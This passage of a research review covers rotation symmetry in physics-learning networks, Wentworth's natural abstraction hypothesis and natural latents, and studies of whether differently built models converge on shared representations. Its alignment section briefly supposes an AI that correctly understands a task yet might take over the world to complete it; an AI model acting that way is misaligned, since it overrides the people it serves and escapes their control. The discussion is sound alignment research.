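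More recent models extrapolate better, at least in a narrow setting. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six large pretrained video generators to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes its support. The adaptation used 5,206 simulated videos, with no equation of motion or penalty for breaking physical laws.

The training objects had equivalent pendulum lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, while some test objects had lengths of 0.70 or 1.76 metres. A pendulum 1.76 metres long takes about 2.66 seconds per small swing, compared with 2.47 seconds for the longest one in training. Li and colleagues inferred the length that best matched each generated motion. In all 36 fits for the three best generators on this test, the inferred length was outside the training range in the correct direction. One of these generators, Wan, had a median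 error of at most 6.3 per cent, while copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14 to 17 per cent.

Two models trained from scratch did this in only 14 to 18 of the 36 fits, even though they were more accurate than Wan on ordinary validation cases. When a scene had three hanging objects, these two models merged them into a single central object like the one in every training video, whereas the pretrained generators kept all three. Pretraining therefore appears to account for much of the improvement since Kang and colleagues' experiments. But the pretraining videos probably included many swinging objects, so the new cases were unlike the data used to adapt the models but not necessarily unlike the pretraining data.

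The same generators can still fail on simple cases. When an object started from rest at 60 degrees, five of the six produced a realistic swing if given two seconds of earlier motion. Given a single frame, only Wan produced a realistic swing, in three of four runs, and another generator left the object hanging motionless at an angle. When a rocking block struck the floor, an extended version of Wan predicted only 31 per cent of the loss of rotation speed.

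When video generators continue a clip that is about to show an everyday accident, they tend to show a routine action instead unless they are given a description of what happens next. A stumbling child, for example, might recover and keep running. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) found this in *Dreaming in Distribution*, using 1,487 videos of events such as falls and cooking mistakes, each cut at the moment when the accident became unavoidable. The results were closer to the real events when the generators received written guidance that another AI model had produced from the earlier frames.

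Video models also have much room for improvement on broader tests. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, revising 57.6 per cent of its samples. According to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), its own model had the highest score among 17 models in September 2026, at 45.5 per cent.

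None of these studies compares otherwise similar video generators with and without a built-in symmetry. They also evaluate the models' videos, whereas researchers looking for Newtonian mechanics inside a network use probes.

### Gravity and other preferred directions

Built-in symmetry does harm when a relevant input is missing, as in the example of charged atoms in an electric field. Gravity can cause the same problem. Suppose a rotation-equivariant model receives the state of a ball at rest, with the ball's position as the origin, but not the direction of gravity. Rotating this input leaves it unchanged, so the model must predict an acceleration that every rotation also leaves unchanged. The only such vector is zero, so the model predicts that a ball released in mid-air will float.

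An engineer can fix this by adding the direction of gravity to the input, as Brehmer and colleagues did with GATr, or by building in only rotations about the vertical axis. Building in the wrong transformations can be worse than building in none, as Adly found with a wrong-group control.

Wang measured the effect of a hidden preferred direction by adding a force along a fixed axis to the 3D world. With 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error across all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84 as the force grew stronger. The unconstrained model's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, because it could learn the new force from familiar orientations. At the strongest force, the equivariant model was still slightly more accurate, but neither model was much better than predicting no change.

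An intermediate design adds an unconstrained part to an equivariant model and penalises the size of that part. In Wang's tests, reducing the penalty let the combined model fit the fixed force much better, but its error again rose steeply on unfamiliar orientations. A partly symmetric model can therefore adapt to a preferred direction, but it is no longer guaranteed to be equivariant.

### When the data are already aligned

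A preferred direction in the data can matter even when the physical law has none. A rotated chair is still a chair, but if every chair in a data set stands upright, orientation helps distinguish chairs from other objects. A rotation-invariant model ignores orientation, so it cannot use this clue or tell a 6 from a 9.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, compared the effects on two data sets whose examples have preferred orientations. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. QM7b contains 7,211 small molecules, and the task was to predict each molecule's dipole moment, a vector that describes how its electric charge is distributed. The dipole errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit.

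| Model | ModelNet40 accuracy, original orientations | ModelNet40 accuracy, random orientations | QM7b dipole error, original orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, no augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% | 100 |
| Unconstrained, augmented in training | 62.0% | 62.4% | 52 |
| Equivariant | 60.1% | the same, by design | 41 |

On ModelNet40, the best choice depends on whether future objects will be aligned like the training set. Ignoring orientation lowers accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points if they are, but using it lowers accuracy by far more if they are not. On QM7b, augmentation and built-in symmetry both improved predictions even for molecules in their original orientations.

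Lawrence and colleagues also proved that augmentation can raise the error even when the true label doesn't depend on orientation. In linear regression with more inputs than examples, an orientation-dependent input may be strongly correlated with a useful invariant one. A model can learn from both, but augmentation makes the orientation-dependent input useless. This result is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's proof that averaging reduces error, because their proof assumes that every orientation is equally common.

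### Testing a data set for preferred directions

Lawrence and colleagues propose a simple test for alignment. They randomly rotate half of a data set and train a small network to tell the rotated half from the rest. If every orientation is equally common in the original data, the network's accuracy on new examples is about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Higher accuracy means that the original data have preferred orientations.

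With random quarter turns, the highest possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × ¾, or 87.5 per cent, even for perfectly aligned data. One of the four turns is zero degrees, so a quarter of the rotated examples stay upright and are indistinguishable from the originals. The network reached 86.9 per cent on handwritten digits, so the digits are almost perfectly aligned. With rotations in three dimensions, it reached 93.9 per cent on ModelNet40 and 98.3 per cent on QM9, a standard set of about 133,000 small molecules.

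The test also works for other symmetries. A language model trained to write crystal structures as text performed worse when its developers shuffled the order of the atoms, even though the order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues' network could tell the shuffled lists from the originals with 95 per cent accuracy, so the originals followed a convention that the language model could use.

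Alignment alone does not determine whether built-in symmetry will hurt. QM9 is more strongly aligned than ModelNet40, yet augmentation or built-in symmetry helped, or did little harm, for nearly all its properties. Lawrence and colleagues therefore also tested how well the label could be predicted from orientation alone. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5 per cent with the original orientations and 8.9 per cent with random ones, so orientation carried some information about the type of object. On the QM9 properties they tested, the original orientations reduced the error by only about 2 to 5 per cent. Built-in symmetry is more likely to hurt when orientation helps to predict the label, though Lawrence and colleagues have not established a threshold.

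This explains why symmetry might do little harm on QM9, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it helps because of the small groups of atoms within each molecule. When they repeated the alignment test on such groups, accuracy fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. The same chemical group can point in many directions even if the software that prepared the data aligned every whole molecule. A network that processes local neighbourhoods can then use rotation symmetry to recognise the group whichever way it points, as in the L-shaped molecule. Lawrence and colleagues have not shown that this causes the improvement, but it would explain how symmetry can help with a new molecule that is not a rotated copy of one in the training set.

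## What are natural abstractions, and how is symmetry related to them?

A natural abstraction is a low-dimensional summary of part of the world that we would expect many different learners to find and use. For example, a network that recognises the same chemical group in many molecules has found a summary that chemists also use. The theory of natural abstractions tries to explain why the group is worth recognising. Rotation symmetry does not explain this, though it may help the network recognise the group at any angle.

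The theory comes mainly from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. One of his examples is a gear. It contains a vast number of atoms, but an engineer needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation, to predict the rest of the gearbox.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

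- The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Learners with very different internal designs converge on roughly the same summaries.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees and cars.

The first claim could be true and the others false, for example if the world allows many equally good summaries and each learner settles on a different one. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth treats abstraction as mostly about how the world is structured, and a learner's internal organisation as a separate matter. His definition therefore does not guarantee that learners converge, and the claim that they do could turn out to be false.

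Learners can converge on the same abstractions without each using all of them. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they acquire one quickly once they see it. Wentworth expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, without a continuum of slightly different tree-like concepts in between. Language gives this some support, because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all conceivable categories.

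Human cultures also provide counterexamples. Traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. They have great difficulty with bird's-eye maps, and Western anthropologists had similar difficulty with the navigators' method. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that both groups chose from the same stock of abstractions and that their tools and goals determined the choice. But unless there is an independent way to list those abstractions, the hypothesis would be compatible with almost any disagreement between learners.

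### What survives a long chain of interactions

Wentworth's first main argument that the world abstracts well is *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message consists of two signs, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each person always passes *a* on correctly but gets *b* wrong one time in ten.

| Steps down the line | Information about the original a | Information about the original b |
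|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |

Far down the line, only a survives. The general proof covers any chain in which each message depends only on the one before. Information about the start can never increase along such a chain and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, further steps lose none of the information that remains. In the limit of a very long chain, information is therefore either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

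In physics, the messages can be the states of a system at successive times. Collisions in a sealed box of gas soon scramble the details of where each molecule was and how fast it moved. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, and these are the quantities that appear in the gas laws.

In 2023 three AI safety researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, published a detailed critique of the theory. They pointed out that the theorem applies only at infinite distances, but people use abstractions at finite ones. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about it long before it reached another galaxy. The theorem also sets no limit on how much information survives. If everyone in the line could copy a million digits perfectly, all million would reach the end. Wentworth had said it was more or less proved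 that such summaries are low-dimensional, and he conceded in reply that he had claimed too much.

### Natural latents and the biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition that works at finite distances. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A latent is natural over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

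- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part from another.
- Redundancy: anyone can work out the latent from any single part. A weaker version requires all the parts but one.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and two well-separated chunks have nothing else in common.

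For example, suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Carol picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has about 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knew which kind of coin she had, she would learn nothing new about the second batch from the first. The kind of coin therefore meets the mediation condition.

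It also meets the redundancy condition almost perfectly, because either batch alone identifies the coin. The 70 per cent coin gives 700 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, so a result of 500 would be nearly 14 standard deviations away.

Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. The full list of results from the first batch satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. A constant, such as the number 7, is recoverable from either batch but doesn't explain why the batches resemble each other.

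Wentworth and Lorell also consider a harder case, where the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias only to within about 3 percentage points, so the bias is only approximately natural. They calculate how well one batch predicts a coarser quantity, the median of the other batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. A rough check gives a similar figure, since biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6 per cent of the range, and for those the median is close to a coin toss. Their general theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

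### When can one learner translate another's concepts?

The main result concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can compute her latent from any latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

In the coin example, the two batches are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain everything they share. Each batch reveals the kind of coin, so Bob's latent must contain that information. Conversely, Bob might use the full list of flips from either batch as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can compute her latent from either list alone. This is the redundancy condition.

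This result supports translation more strongly than convergence. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. A natural latent may also not exist. For example, two coin flips that match 90 per cent of the time have no exact natural latent, because neither flip determines anything about the other with certainty. The theorem also does not show that training leads a network to represent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often should, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, and a system with limited capacity benefits from small summaries.

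A translation can also exist without being usable. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that the earlier results rely on information theory, which doesn't account for how a system stores its information. If Bob stored the kind of coin in encrypted form, the information would still be there, but Alice might need an infeasible amount of computation to extract it. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap.

### From symmetries to conserved quantities

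*The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) restates the Telephone Theorem in terms of conserved quantities. In physics, many conserved quantities come from symmetries. Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether proved in the 1910s, derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of a system's laws. Symmetry under shifts in time gives conservation of energy, symmetry under shifts in space gives conservation of momentum, and rotation symmetry gives conservation of angular momentum.

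The two atoms joined by a spring provide a simple case. Shifting both by the same distance t leaves the energy E unchanged:

E(x₁ + t, x₂ + t) = E(x₁, x₂).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to t must be zero. That derivative is minus the sum of the two forces, so the forces must cancel, as (2, 0) and (−2, 0) do, and the total momentum stays constant.

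A short post, *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, combines this with Wentworth's theory and concludes that "sufficient statistics = conserved quantities = symmetries". A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a question. To estimate a coin's bias, for example, the number of heads and the number of flips are enough. The post presents its argument as brainstorming, and several of the steps are conjectures.

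The author's main example is a flower. It is hard to say which information about a flower is conserved, but easy to list changes that leave it recognisable, such as moving it, viewing it from another angle, letting it bloom or wilt, or replacing its molecules. Some machine learning methods already work this way, distorting a picture and training the network to give the original and the distorted version similar internal descriptions.

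Wentworth replied that a related idea had helped him develop an earlier definition of natural abstractions. The idea was John Baez and Brendan Fong's version of Noether's theorem for random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. In this version, a quantity is conserved if each step of the process multiplies it by 1. In the whispered message, each step multiplies the expected value of a by 1 and that of b by 0.8. After ten steps, b's correlation with its starting value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is why so little information about that value remains.

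The equation in the post is too simple because it merges two relationships. Noether's theorem connects a symmetry of the laws with a quantity that is conserved over time. The flower test concerns descriptions that stay the same under transformations of the object. Angular momentum, for example, is conserved because the laws have rotational symmetry, but it is a vector, so it rotates when the system rotates. In neural network terms, it is equivariant rather than invariant.

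Many useful properties also persist without a corresponding continuous symmetry. For example, a gear keeps its number of teeth because steel is hard. A commenter on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* observed that most large-scale properties are conserved only under certain conditions. A material may keep its colour only until it melts.

The coin example gives a better link between symmetry and natural latents, without Noether's theorem. Reordering a sequence of flips doesn't change its probability, a property called permutation symmetry. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for an infinite sequence, the flips behave as if someone had chosen a bias at random and then made every flip independently with that bias. The symmetry therefore guarantees a latent, the bias, that satisfies mediation. The bias also satisfies redundancy, because any long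 batch of flips approximately reveals it.

### The case for symmetry-based representations

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) argue more broadly, in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, that a good internal representation, in a brain or a machine, should reflect the transformations physicists use to identify objects and their properties. Physicists do this by finding what stays the same under those transformations. Higgins and colleagues base their argument on the fact that brains evolved in a world governed by physics, and that the tasks people care about involve physical objects.

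They favour equivariant representations over invariant ones. Suppose a network sorts pictures of robots into those with bodies and those without. An invariant representation could discard everything else, including the shape of each robot's arms, and would then be useless for grouping the robots by their arms. An equivariant representation keeps this information but organises it, for example by letting one set of features change with the arms and another with the head.

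This argument addresses the gap that the encryption example exposed. Higgins and colleagues compare a good representation to decimal notation, which made arithmetic much easier without adding any information about the numbers. Symmetry can determine part of the format in which a network stores information. For example, two tensor field networks store directions as vectors that rotate in a known way, which should make it easier to translate between their representations.

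But equivariant features can be a good format without being abstractions. They can preserve nearly everything about an object, including its pose, whereas an abstraction discards most of the detail. Their paper is a review that argues for a research direction. Its strongest support comes from networks that learned tasks more efficiently with built-in symmetries, and it describes the evidence from brains as only beginning to emerge.

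### Coordinates, particles and trees

Passive symmetries come only from the way people describe the world. For example, the numbering of atoms in a molecule is arbitrary, so a model that gives the same energy after someone renumbers them has avoided an error but has not discovered a fact about molecules. Only active symmetries, which are properties of the world itself, could count as discoveries about it.

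Natural latents also depend on how a system is described, which Chan, Lang and Jenner considered a serious problem. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, either both on the left or both on the right. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so this information is redundant. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the distance may not, so the redundancy can disappear.

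Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred way to divide a system into parts, because things interact locally. On this view, each part should be a region of space, and people may recode the information within a region however they like. The mathematics supports allowing this recoding, since recoding one part reversibly does not change what anyone can infer from it. Problems arise only with descriptions that mix parts, such as the centre of mass. Jenner remained doubtful, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that physicists use all the time.

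Everyday concepts are harder to connect with symmetry. A tree is still a tree after it is moved or turned, but the same is true of a rock, so this symmetry cannot distinguish them. The changes that seem more specific to trees do not form a group. A tree that loses one leaf is still a tree, but removing enough of it leaves a stump, and no simple transformation turns the stump back into a tree.

Redundancy explains the concept of a tree better than permutation symmetry does. Wentworth points out that if only one tree remained, much of its DNA would be useless for predicting anything far away. Because many trees have similar DNA, studying a few of them reveals a lot about the rest. Permutation symmetry would treat individual trees as interchangeable examples, as with the coin, but someone would first have to decide which objects are interchangeable, and that decision already requires the concept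 of a tree.

Built-in rotation symmetry therefore addresses only a small part of the hypothesis. It determines how a model handles an object's orientation, but the model must still learn which objects and categories are worth representing.

### What a shared bias does to evidence

Suppose several models all treat rotated molecules alike. Whether this is evidence about the world depends on how the models came to do so.

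Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that atomic forces have no preferred direction. An equivariant model will treat rotated molecules alike whether or not this hypothesis is true, so observing that it does, even in a hundred such models, leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Now suppose an unconstrained model would learn the symmetry 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Observing that it has learned the symmetry raises the probability to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them.

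However, few unconstrained models provide a clean test of whether a model would discover symmetry unaided. PET, for example, learned rotation symmetry from randomly rotated structures whose labels already had that symmetry built in, so its success is only weak evidence.

The Vision Transformer's position vectors are a better example of discovery, because the network learned the two-dimensional layout of a picture from the contents of the patches. Finding the same layout in a convolutional network would not be evidence of discovery, because its designers built it in.

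Equivariant models can still provide evidence through their accuracy. If the built-in assumption is wrong, their predictions should be less accurate, as they were when Wang added a hidden force along a fixed axis. Agreement between equivariant models can also be evidence about anything the symmetry doesn't determine. If two of them independently learned the same relationship between a bond's length and its energy, their shared symmetry would not explain the agreement.

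Unconstrained models also have influences in common, including similar architectures, training methods and data. SimpleFold, for example, was trained largely on structures predicted by other models. If its prediction of how a protein folds matches AlphaFold 2's, the match may come from that training data. Agreement would be most informative between models that differ in architecture, training data and kind of input, and whose developers did not supply the abstraction in question.

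### The theory since 2023

Natural latents answer one of the main objections in the 2023 critique, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about them apply to finite systems and allow for approximation. The theorems still require the two learners' predictions to match exactly, although Wentworth has suggested ways around this.

A natural latent is deterministic if each part almost completely determines its value. The condition for a stochastic natural latent is weaker, since one part may leave its value uncertain as long as a second part does not reduce that uncertainty. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give the clean guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error.

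In August 2025 they announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but other researchers found a flaw in it. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a proof for two parts, verified in the proof-checking language Lean. It guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. If the stochastic error is 0.001 bits, the deterministic error could be up to 1.8 bits, which is too large to be useful for a latent as simple as the kind of coin. Further work with AI models soon reduced the factor to 96, and the limit in the same example to about 0.1 bits. The factor cannot go below about 1.95.

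Empirical work has moved more slowly. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that the project had produced no major experiments, since Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory before building a case to persuade others. *The Plan* (2025), an update on his research, still proposes to test the mathematics by applying it to many ordinary physical systems.

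The theory also barely covers learning. Tahmasebi and Jegelka can calculate how much a symmetry reduces the number of examples needed in kernel regression, but no comparable theorem gives how many examples or how much computation a network needs to find a natural latent. Without one, the hypothesis does not predict when convergence should appear as models grow.

### Why the hypothesis matters for alignment

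People care about things like trees, music and other people, which nobody knows how to define in terms of atoms. If an AI system's concepts were entirely unlike people's, its developers would struggle to specify what they wanted or to check what it was planning. If the system used roughly the same concepts as people, developers could look for those concepts inside it.

Wentworth's preferred route to alignment relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *The Plan* (2023), researchers would first learn enough about abstraction and agency to interpret an AI system reliably. They would then search its internal concepts for a good target and redirect its planning towards it. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may instead have to train systems to use human concepts, or find some other way to communicate goals.

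Even a strong form of the hypothesis would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a system can have a concept of what people want without acting on it. Wentworth gives the example of an AI system told to put a strawberry on a plate. With a precise concept of a strawberry, it would produce a real one rather than an imitation, but it might still take over the world to do so.

Human values may also be less natural than the things people value. Wentworth has put the probability that the things people value are natural abstractions at 85 per cent or more, but he is less sure about values themselves, which differ between cultures. A concept such as justice may depend on instincts from humans' particular evolutionary history. A learner without that history could model trees, molecules and falling objects very well and still disagree with humans about what counts as just.

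## Do differently built models arrive at the same picture of the physical world?

Differently built models agree on broad structure but less on detail. Image and language models tend to sort things into the same broad categories, and accurate models of materials have similar internal representations whether or not rotation symmetry is built in. Some of this agreement comes from shared training data, and some from the way researchers measure it. A model can agree with others and predict accurately without learning a physical law that it can apply to new problems.

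### How to compare two representations

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and the individual numbers in one may not correspond to those in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates inputs to one another. If one network gives a dog and a wolf similar lists, researchers check whether the other does too.

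*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a nearest-neighbour score to compare models. To compare an image model with a language model, the researchers give the first a set of pictures and the second their captions. For each picture, they list the k other pictures that the image model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model. The item's score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If k is 2, and the nearest neighbours of a dog are a wolf and a fox in the image model but a wolf and a cat in the language model, the dog scores 0.5. The overall score is the average over all items. With n items, unrelated representations would score about k/(n − 1).

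Two other common measures use every pair of inputs, however far apart. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs by their distance in each model, then correlates the rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pairwise similarities themselves, and the largest differences between inputs dominate the result.

Model stitching is a more practical test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then check whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study that stitched together networks trained on two different image collections and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

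### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data and tasks. It is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and models increasingly capture the world that produces them. The hypothesis goes further than the natural abstraction hypothesis in that it concerns whole representations, not just low-dimensional summaries.

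"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The paper then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, though neither had been trained on the other's kind of data.

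Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the same best solution. Huh and colleagues accept that differences between the senses may limit convergence, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

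### How much of the agreement comes from the measure?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can look more alike without being more alike. The first is width, because CKA gives a positive score even to random, unrelated representations when they have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

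They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They count only similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. When they applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. They see this as refining the original hypothesis.

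Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the other vehicles. With millions of pictures, an image model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items and still compared the ten nearest neighbours, the agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not by itself make agreement impossible.

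A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, and when k was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories, but each organises the inputs within a category differently. Among 55 language models, recent ones no longer became more similar to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to text prediction.

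Short captions might explain the mismatch, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, measured by CKA, image and language models agreed 83 to 92 per cent as much as different image models agreed with each other. Measured by RSA, which is more sensitive to detail, the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. The RSA score was 0.75 when they kept only the three largest directions of variation in each representation, and 0.55 when they included all directions.

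*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that such scores still understate agreement. It treats a picture and its caption as two noisy observations of one scene, and models the CKA score as the true alignment multiplied by a reliability factor for each kind of data. If the true alignment were 0.8 and the reliabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the observed score would be about 0.5. Correcting for reliability changed which models ranked highest and how similarity appeared to change with scale, so the size of the remaining mismatch is still in dispute.

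These results weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than the natural abstraction hypothesis. If models share only a few broad dimensions, they do not share a complete picture of reality, but they may still share the summaries that Wentworth's theory is about.

### Human data and human categories

Even the agreement on broad categories may have a simpler explanation. People chose what to photograph and describe, so both the images and the text consist mostly of things that people can see and name at the scale of everyday life. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on categories. They compare image and language models to animals with different senses, such as a tick that detects heat and a bat that uses echoes, whose perceived worlds may overlap only a little.

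A defender can reply that people have a word for dogs because dogs really resemble one another, so human categories already reflect the structure of the world. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But models trained on human data cannot test this claim, because they would learn the category of dogs whether it came from nature or from human interests.

Philosophers raise a related problem about what a representation refers to. Suppose a feature responds to every horse and also to cows seen in the dark. It could mean "horse" and be mistaken about the cows, or mean "horse or cow in the dark" and make no mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores based on correlations cannot show which meaning is right, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations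 align but rejects the Platonic account of why. It objects that the account treats reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation and so is not something that representations could converge on.

### Do models of matter agree?

Models of molecules and materials provide a test that depends less on everyday human categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others take protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary text. Several chemical models read molecules as strings of symbols, such as "CCO" for ethanol. The researchers gave the models structures from five data sets and compared their last hidden layers using several measures.

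Models with the same kind of input were the most similar, but models with different kinds of input also agreed. String-based models resembled interatomic potentials more than language models had resembled vision models in the earlier work. General language models given the same strings did about as well as the chemical ones. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the choice of molecules, which were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string contained most of the relevant information.

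The interatomic potentials also became more alike as they improved. On familiar materials, potentials with smaller energy errors had representations closer to those of UMA, the most accurate model. This is partly expected, because all these potentials learned to predict energies calculated with density functional theory, and Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that networks with similar outputs also have similar internal activity. The agreement with string-based models is more surprising because those models did not train on energies. But chemists designed the strings to list atoms and bonds, so those models got two important abstractions from people.

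Models did not need built-in rotation symmetry to form similar representations. The version of Orb v3 that derives forces from an energy has no such symmetry in its architecture, yet its representations were very similar to those of the equivariant potentials MACE and EquiformerV2. The version that predicts forces directly was much less similar. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the difference to a training penalty that discourages the first version's energy from changing under rotation. But the two versions also differ in whether they conserve energy, so the comparison does not show that learned rotation symmetry caused the agreement.

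For familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. An eSEN model was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to another eSEN model trained on different data. This suggests that the potentials have learned peculiarities of their data sets as well as the physics common to all of them.

The pattern reversed on molecules from OMol25, which are unlike the materials on which most of the potentials had trained. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, and their representations contained almost the same limited information. The representations now grouped by architecture instead of by training data. The nearest-neighbour score fell, but measures of overall structure showed more agreement than on familiar materials. High agreement can therefore mean that models have failed in the same way. An accurate model's representations can also differ from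 the others, as those of a version of MACE trained on small molecules did. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that this model learned a solution specific to small molecules, because it did worse than Orb v3 on a more varied test.

### Rotated copies inside image networks

To find out what a network's features detect, which similarity scores do not show, researchers examine individual neurons and the weights that connect them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. Convolution copies each feature to every position, but the network's architecture does not require copies at different angles.

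The network learned such copies anyway, including ten curve detectors that each responded to the same curve at a different angle. When the researchers rotated a curve, the activity moved from one detector to the next, much as rotating the input moves the response maps in Cohen and Welling's networks. The connections also rotated along with the features, since each curve detector received positive weights from earlier detectors for the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite one.

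Rotated copies of the same detector were common in early layers, which detect edges and textures. In the middle layers they became less prominent, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dogs' snouts pointing left and right, became common. This fits the symmetries of photographs, where an edge can lie at any angle but a dog is usually upright and may face either way.

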